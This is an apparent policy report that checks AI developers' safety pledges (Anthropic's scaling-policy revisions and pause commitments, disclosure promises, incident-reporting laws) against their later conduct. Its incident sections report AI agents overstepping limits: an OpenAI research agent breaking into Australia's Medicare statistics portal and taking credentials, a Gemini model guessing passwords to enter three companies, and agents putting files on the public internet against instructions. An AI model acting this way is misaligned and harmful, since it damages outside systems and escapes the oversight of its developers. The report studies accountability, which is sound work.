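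The first version of the policy, dated September 19, 2023, made this kind of restraint a rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next AI Safety Level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Because the pledge covered training, it could have stopped a model's development long before release.

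Anthropic also promised to plan one level ahead. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 from the start and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A company that has finished an ASL-3 model is probably already working on a stronger one, so it should know by then what the stronger one will require.

Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding law. Both happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and GovAI credits these documents with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union.

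### The 2024 revision

Anthropic kept the pledge in version 2.0, of October 15, 2024, but changed much of the policy around it. The term "ASL", which had referred to both models and safeguards, now referred only to safeguards. Anthropic tied these to capability thresholds, so that a particular dangerous ability would require particular protections. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required itself to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, the rule it later applied to Opus 4. This rule is more cautious, but outsiders have no fixed score to check.

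With the revision, Anthropic published a list of its lapses under version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

These were small failures, and outsiders would have had trouble finding them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. After missing the deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that a three-month cycle led to rushed work. The change may well have led to better tests, but it also shows how easily a company can resolve a breach by relaxing the rule it broke.

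### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its promise to define ASL-4, although it said it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed that standard.

A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In version 2.1, of March 31, 2025, it had set out the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, including substantially helping a moderately resourced state program develop weapons and fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

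Obsolete reports that Anthropic's 2023 pledge covered "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds, and that the company was to define these evaluations before training ASL-3 models. They are tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold. The 2025 policy had no such detailed tests, so Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 only by judging the model against a general description.

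The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had dropped the promise. The policy's main version history did not mention the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that it cannot simply change the policy at any time, because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. The trust was behind schedule in appointing directors. It was due to appoint three of five by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total.

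In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in general. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company tries out, finds problems with and improves. He suggests that critics look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often the company revises it and whether it eventually resolves the questions it left open. Anthropic does well on frequency of revision but badly on resolving open questions, at least for ASL-4, where it removed the obligation to answer the question instead of answering it.

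### A change eight days before the release

Anthropic had dropped the ASL-4 promise seven months before it released Opus 4. In version 2.2, dated May 14, eight days before the release, it also changed a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security must protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

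Anthropic called this a minor revision. It probably affected few people, but a skilled employee with access to the model's weights is among those best placed to steal them. A reader of the March version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic meant to guard against such an employee acting alone. The change may only have spelled out what the company had always intended. Still, Anthropic narrowed the written standard just before first applying it to a model. When it announced that it had met ASL-3, the requirements were easier to meet than they had been two weeks earlier.

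### How version 3.0 replaced the pledge

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had dealt with them. It would have had to pause only if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

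Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between its own commitments and those recommendations widens as the danger grows.

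| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it thinks a frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same for well-resourced groups, which probably requires much stronger security |
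| AI that dramatically speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work, and publish reports with outside review | The same for users backed by leading states, and for the developer's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. In the third, it concedes that it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

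Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both depend on models it calls "highly capable", meaning models that could double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".
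- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a risk report every three to six months and to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

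This has one advantage over the old pledge, because Anthropic may be more willing to admit a danger if it can continue afterward. A company that must stop when a model crosses a line has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't.

The conditions for a delay are very demanding, though. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so uncertainty led to more protection. Version 3.0 requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors. Because they rarely reveal what they are training, Anthropic is usually uncertain about them and can therefore continue.

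There is also a problem if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose three developers are a few months apart and all think the next step is too dangerous. None has a significant lead, so none has to stop for the first reason. None can show that the others have contained the risk, so none has to stop for the second. All three continue, although each has a policy of pausing in some circumstances. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the software blog Tech Trenches repeats its criticism of an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never slow down.

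### Whether one developer's pause lowers the risk

Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge because it believed that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer stops while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", but looked likely enough to prepare for.

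This argument works only if a pause by one developer raises the risk from the others enough to offset the risk it removes. Suppose that four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The risk from each of the other three would have to rise from 2% to about 2.7%, an increase of a third, to cancel this benefit. If the developer that pauses is more careful and has a risk of only 1%, an increase of about a sixth is enough.

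The percentages are invented, but they illustrate the central point that a pause by one developer lowers the total risk unless it makes the others noticeably more dangerous. A pause might make them more dangerous by sending them customers, money and staff, or it might make them less dangerous. Amodei concedes in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops relieves some of the pressure on everyone behind it.

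Anthropic's argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control or theft. One company's pause may prevent little misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can turn to another developer's model. But a model that a company never trains can't break out of its test environment, and nobody can steal its weights. The automated-research threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out in February involves loss of control and theft at least as much as misuse.

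How much safety research a developer would lose by pausing depends on the length of the pause. Its models would still be very informative after several months, but after several years they would be poor substitutes for the ones other companies were using. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He had thought pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers ahead. By that reasoning, pausing became more useful over the period in which Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

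Anthropic's own history is also some evidence against the fear of falling behind. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and by March 2024 it had what was by some measures the most capable public model. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in 2026, and that September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described the company as winning the race. In both cases Anthropic delayed a release but could keep training, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of halting development.

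Amodei's belief in a "race to the top" also fits awkwardly with the argument. He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and job candidates mention it to competitors, they become much more interested in it. Something similar happened in September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and OpenAI followed. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so competitors might not copy a pause as readily. But if setting an example works as well as Amodei thinks, other developers might soon join a pause that one starts alone.

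Anthropic had a good argument against promising to stop for as long as it takes, whatever anyone else does, but a weaker one for dropping every pause that doesn't depend on competitors. It could have promised to stop for three months, for example, and then reassess in public. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the basic case for restraint is that safety work needs time at every stage, even if AI does most of the work. A limited pause would provide some of that time without committing the company to fall far behind.

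### The pauses and delays of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy again on April 2, 2026, and made explicit that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thought them appropriate. It said this had also been true under version 3.0. The wording did not commit Anthropic to pausing, but the company used that freedom within four months.

The first pauses followed security incidents. Anthropic reported in an August 31 post that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and had halted external cyber evaluations from July 23, two days after OpenAI said that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. A week after that halt began, Anthropic disclosed its own test-time breaches, which it found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that has just found such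 a problem has strong reasons to stop the affected work, whatever its policy requires.

The delay to pre-training was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. He announced on November 30 that the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, and it "will extend the delay" if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

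Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also replacing outside software with its own and had begun to assess, before adopting major changes to its training methods, whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

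Some news reports describe a pause in releases, which appears to be a separate measure. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* lists three steps: the delay to pre-training, a delay to the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and a recent pause in the general release of new frontier models. The release pause had limits, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Tech Trenches describes the pause as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves its safeguards against misuse.

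Amodei wrote in September that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, although he had a coordinated slowdown in mind. Six weeks is short by comparison, but he calls the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Moving staff from pre-training and RL to safety work may matter more than the delay, because it also gives up some capability research. A company that only postponed a training run could spend the time preparing to train faster.

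Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody can confirm a delay. But as the blog reports, Anthropic had mentioned the delay on October 26 in the filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently chosen to postpone pre-training by "more than a month". Because a false statement in the filing could have legal consequences, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision before the original start date and five weeks before the essay.

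### Slowing down without a clear duty

Version 3.0 probably didn't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic had told investors that it had crossed its threshold for AI-driven progress, which is essentially the same test that makes a model "highly capable". But it was hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, given Amodei's statement that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It was also hard to claim that every competitor had contained the risk, because several developers had reported breaches since July.

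The delay is evidence that Anthropic's caution doesn't depend entirely on written rules. It also counts against the February argument, because Anthropic slowed down alone and evidently did not think that this would make the world less safe. The company can reply that it never opposed all pauses, only a promise to pause regardless of circumstances. That reply is consistent, but it makes the delay a less useful guide to what Anthropic will do next. People outside the company can plan around a promise, but they can only guess how Anthropic will use its discretion when it has more to lose from a delay.

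A pause may now cost Anthropic more. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company listed on the stock market on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at about $1.3 trillion. The company had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Shareholders therefore knew this could happen, but they can still object when it does.

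So far investors have not visibly punished the company. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. A major index was adding the stock that day, so index funds had to buy it, and the filing had disclosed the delay a month before. A harder test would be a longer delay, or one that held back a product while a competitor released its own.

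Karpf had raised a related objection before the listing. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doubted that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was leading that race while preparing to sell shares. His argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because whoever runs the company next will face the same incentives.

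Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he doesn't ask the public to rely on self-regulation. His proposal is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that it would bind every developer. It follows from the reasons the company gave in February. The November essay rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Until such a law exists, what remains of the original pledge is Amodei's remark in that essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he is confident that the company would notice this and then act on it. The 2023 pledge had the same weakness, since Anthropic judged its own models then too, but to a lesser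 degree, because it named capabilities and safeguards that others could ask about.

### A finding for each version

No public evidence shows that the original pledge ever forced Anthropic to pause. The company had safeguards ready for Opus 4, and it replaced the pledge before reporting that any model had crossed a higher threshold. The promise to extend the current delay if necessary *cannot be checked* yet, because it falls due in January 2027 and Anthropic has not said what progress would satisfy it.

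| Version | Pledge | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Define ASL-4 by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | *Changed before it fell due*, in October 2024 |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Finish a round of tests every three months | *Broken* once, by three days, on Anthropic's own account |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | *Cannot be checked*, because Anthropic reported no model that needed more than its existing safeguards while this version was in force |
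| 2.1 (March 2025) | Protect ASL-3 models from theft, with an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | *Changed before it fell due*, eight days before the release of Opus 4 |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | *Kept* for misuse of Opus 4 in biology; *cannot be checked* for theft; *changed before it fell due* for higher thresholds |
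| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay when clearly ahead, or until its protections match those of careful competitors | *Cannot be checked*, because the conditions depend on Anthropic's private view of its competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Commitments that still depend on competitors | *Cannot be checked*, for the same reason |

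## Promises to disclose: safety reports and incidents

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, it took on new duties to publish risk reports. A promise to disclose is less demanding than a promise to stop, because the developer can keep working. But outsiders need disclosure to check almost every other promise, and owners of computer systems need it to fix weaknesses that AI agents have found.

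### What developers promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report on every significant new public model more powerful than the existing frontier. Each report would cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on society and the results of testers' attacks on the model. The companies did not commit to a deadline for publishing the reports.

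In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them. They included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not signed in 2023. The companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

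OpenAI reviewed its own record just before the Paris summit in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It listed the system cards it had published since 2023, including one from August 2024 for GPT-4o, which had come out that May. OpenAI evidently did not think the 2023 commitment required a report on the day of release. It also promised to publish a card for deep research, a newly launched research agent, "before we expand access". It kept this small promise, which had a clear deadline, by publishing the card on February 25, 2025, the day it opened the tool to more subscribers.

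The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. Nobody can enforce the one-page accord in court, but Trump called it "morally binding".

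Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method.

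None of these layers involves telling the public anything. In 2023 the companies promised public reports, whereas under the accord the auditor reports to the board. An audit can go deeper than a public report because the auditor may see confidential material, but people outside the company learn at most that an audit took place.

The government has kept some of its own rules confidential too. Newsday reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order letting federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Three months later, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates was still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders don't know what the reviewers look for or what a developer has agreed to show them.

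### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Three releases in 2025 tested the earlier promises.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Lag | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | None to measure | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days | None at launch |

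Google had said it would publish a model card (its name for a system card) once Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. It published one two months before that point, so by its own account it was early. But Google had first released the model as "experimental", while calling it its most intelligent yet, and opened it to free users within days. The risk to the public depends on who can use a model, whatever the developer calls the release, and someone who wanted to misuse this one did not have to wait for general availability.

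OpenAI's explanation is stronger. The White House commitment covered models more powerful than anything already released, and OpenAI's own reasoning models were more capable than GPT-4.1 in many respects. In May 2025, OpenAI also published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page. But the exemption lets OpenAI decide what counts as a frontier model, and a model can be worse than its rivals overall but better at one dangerous task. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism with a short report explaining why it thought GPT-4.1 added no serious risk.

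xAI has the weakest case. It presented Grok 4 as the best model in the world, so it could hardly argue that the model was too minor for a report. Researchers at competing companies criticized the launch at the time. xAI had already missed a deadline of its own: in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would revise it within three months, but the finished version came out in August, on the same day as the Grok 4 card.

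A late report is a problem even if its contents are reassuring. Customers may build products on a model in its first weeks, which makes the model expensive to withdraw by the time outsiders can read about the tests. Critics also need to see a weak test plan early enough to point out what is missing while the developer can still correct it.

OpenAI did better with its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It published its safety overview when it released the model, and included unwelcome findings about monitoring. Since January 2026, California law has also required companies that sell frontier models in the state to publish a report at release.

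### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A safety report describes what a developer found before release. Developers have also had to decide what to disclose when a model does something harmful during training or testing, and they have often taken months to disclose it.

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The company never intended to release the model, which ran without the full safeguards of public products. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found that it could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

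According to OpenAI's later account, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands and wrote files there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The company also found activity on the websites of three other Australian agencies. In one case, an agent had used an exposed access key to query a state health department's reporting system.

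Documents released in the Australian parliament make it possible to date each step.

| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By August 12 | 54 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | September 10 | At least 29 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | September 15 | 5 |
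| The breach becomes public | September 24 | 9 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. With both dates in the same time zone, the delay was 83 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives August 11 as the date of discovery, which is probably the American date of the same event.

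About two thirds of the delay passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. It found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search records of earlier training and tests. Better monitoring during those runs would have shortened this part of the delay. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialized chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

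OpenAI chose to wait the remaining month. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave the same reason to the parliamentary inquiry in October but conceded that the response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information.

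From August 12 until September 15, the portal stayed online with a weakness that OpenAI knew about but the portal's owner did not. A criminal could have found the same weakness during those 34 days. Services Australia confirmed it five days after the email arrived, even though a weekend fell in between and its staff did not open the message for almost 36 hours.

The notice was still incomplete after the month of checking. In the September 10 email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By September 28, the company said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned this in between, or the two statements may refer to different kinds of credentials. The agency had included the first statement in a briefing to its minister that rated the incident "low impact".

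OpenAI also sent the notice to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay, and he later also called the method of notification unacceptable. He is right that a company of OpenAI's size could have telephoned someone. But the Australian government was slow too. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to say anything publicly without its agreement. The government therefore shares responsibility for the two weeks between the email and the public announcement.

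OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reported that the company offered to help the affected agencies, pay for stronger cyber defenses and set up an Australian task force. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. Sending the email deserves some credit, since a company that expects only punishment for late disclosure has a reason to stay silent.

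### Incidents that others reported first

Google took longer to disclose its incident. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this on September 18, between 110 and 140 days later depending on the day in May, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. At one company the model guessed passwords, KTVU reported, and for the other two it came across login details in a repository that anyone could read.

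KTVU does not say when Google learned of the intrusions, so the delay can't be split into time to discover and time to disclose, as it can for Medicare. If Google discovered them in May, it kept quiet for almost four months. If it discovered them in September, it disclosed them quickly, but its monitoring had failed to catch what its own model was doing. Google could settle the question by publishing the date it discovered them.

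Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on July 30, roughly three to four months after the earliest one. Like OpenAI in the Medicare case, it found them by reviewing its own records after someone else's incidents had become public. It announced them only a week after halting external hacking tests, so the time from discovery to disclosure was probably short.

Other incidents became public because outsiders reported them first. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages, only after third parties had reported it. The same article describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it.

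OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by arguing that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. A developer needs some rule of this kind because it can't publish every odd thing a model does. But if agents keep doing something after the developer has reported it and tried to stop it, another report would still be news, because it would show the public that the remedy did not work.

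### OpenAI's timetable for reporting misalignment

OpenAI wrote down a rule in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, six days after its email to Services Australia. The framework came with six reports on incidents from the previous year. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. In another, from April 2026, an agent put files on the public internet to share them with other agents, although the group was supposed to work only with local files.

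Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then sort it into one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little more investigation within six business days.
- It aims to publish a case that needs a minor investigation within twelve.
- It sets no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company.

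Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare breach belonged on the third track, which would explain why it was not among the six reports. OpenAI promises "an initial notice as soon as possible" for such cases but sets no deadline, so the incidents that harm outsiders have the loosest timetable. Delaying publication while a weakness is still open makes sense, because a public report could lead attackers to it. That reason does not apply to a private warning to the owner, who needs it most while the weakness is open. OpenAI could have set a deadline of a few days for private warnings and left only the public report without one.

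On September 18 an official in the minister's office in Canberra read news coverage of the framework's two deadlines and asked whether they applied to the Medicare breach, because the government did not know when OpenAI might disclose the breach publicly.

OpenAI warned that its reports were not a complete list and did not show how often misalignment occurs. It also wants other developers to agree on common criteria. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying no industry-wide standard exists, and notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. A shared standard would protect the more open companies, which now attract bad publicity for incidents that less open competitors might never disclose.

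### From promises to legal duties

California, the European Union and New York have turned parts of these promises into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show they comply with the act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

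| Law | Reports on models | Reports on incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release | To a state agency within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| EU act and code | Give the EU's AI Office a safety report, normally before release, and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk | To the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
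| New York | Publish a safety framework | To the state within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

All three cover false statements as well as missing ones. In California, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its own framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule gives legal weight to documents that developers once treated as statements of intent. It also gives developers a reason to write less in them, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

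A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is about what OpenAI spends in two days on searching its old records. For a developer of that size, the lawsuit and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

Probably none of the incident deadlines applied to OpenAI's case, although its 29 days were nearly twice California's limit, almost six times the EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and almost ten times New York's. New York's law was not in force. California's act defines a critical safety incident mostly as one that involves death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and no published evidence suggests that it tried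 to deceive OpenAI.

The EU rules mainly concern models on the European market, but the model that broke into an Australian server was internal. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases" that involve evading oversight. It promises to report incidents within the legal deadlines once it decides they are reportable. These rules cover experimental models in training, like the one that caused the trouble in June and July, least well.

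A second gap in the laws is that their deadlines begin only when the developer discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred, so they do not cover the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes only anonymous summaries, so the public and the owner of a breached server may still learn nothing from the reports.

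Audits could help with the first of these problems, because an auditor can ask whether a company would notice a breach. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. The Australian government also plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

Enforcement has barely begun. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, asking a court to order changes at the company. The case may show to what extent a published safety promise is legally binding. In Australia, officials were still examining whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

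### Findings by company

| Company | Promise | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publish a card for deep research before expanding access | *Kept* |
| OpenAI | Report on significant new models (2023) | *Disputed* for GPT-4.1, because the company and its critics disagree about whether the promise covered it |
| OpenAI | Publish simpler misalignment cases within 6 or 12 business days | *Cannot be checked*, because outsiders do not see when a case enters a track |
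| Google | Report on significant new models (2023) | *Disputed* for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people could use for 22 days without a model card |
| xAI | Revise its draft safety framework within three months | *Broken*, by about three months |
| xAI | Be open about how it applies its safety framework (2024) | *Cannot be checked* for Grok 4, because the promise had no deadline and broad exceptions |
| Anthropic | Report on significant new models (2023) | *Kept* for Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, whose system cards came out with the models |
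| All six signatories | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (2026) | *Cannot be checked*, because the accord does not require anyone to publish the results |

This report does not label the delays over the Medicare portal and the Gemini intrusions, because none of the commitments to governments set a deadline for telling the victim of an incident, and OpenAI published its own timetable only after it had sent the email.

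## How to check a pledge against later conduct

The eight cases contain several dozen pledges, and many overlap because one model can fall under several rules. The table compares twenty of the most important pledges.

| Risk | Pledge | Step it had to precede | Conduct | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Anthropic: protect Claude Opus 4 against misuse | Release | Classifiers ran from launch | *Kept* |
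| Help with biological weapons | OpenAI: protect ChatGPT agent against misuse | Release | Refusals, monitors and account reviews ran from launch | *Kept* |
| Theft of a dangerous model | Anthropic: meet its ASL-3 security standard | Release | Claimed to meet it and listed its controls | *Cannot be checked* |
| Theft of a dangerous model | OpenAI: meet its High security standard | Further development | Listed some measures, made no claim to meet the standard | *Cannot be checked* |
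| Hacking by users | Anthropic: keep Mythos Preview from the public | General release | Gave it only to approved organizations | *Kept* |
| Hacking by users | Anthropic: build strong safeguards for similar models | General release | Released Fable 5 with classifiers; a government order took it offline three days later | *Disputed* |
| Hacking by users | OpenAI: protect GPT-5.3-Codex against misuse | Release | Named several safeguards at launch | *Kept* |
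| Hacking by the model itself | OpenAI: guard GPT-5.3-Codex against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Said the rule did not apply | *Disputed* |
| Critical hacking ability | OpenAI: specify a Critical standard | Further development of GPT-6 Astra | Paused part of the work, published no standard | *Disputed* |
| Critical hacking ability | OpenAI: update its framework | Having a Critical model | Declared Astra Critical under the old framework | *Broken*, if an expectation counts as a pledge |
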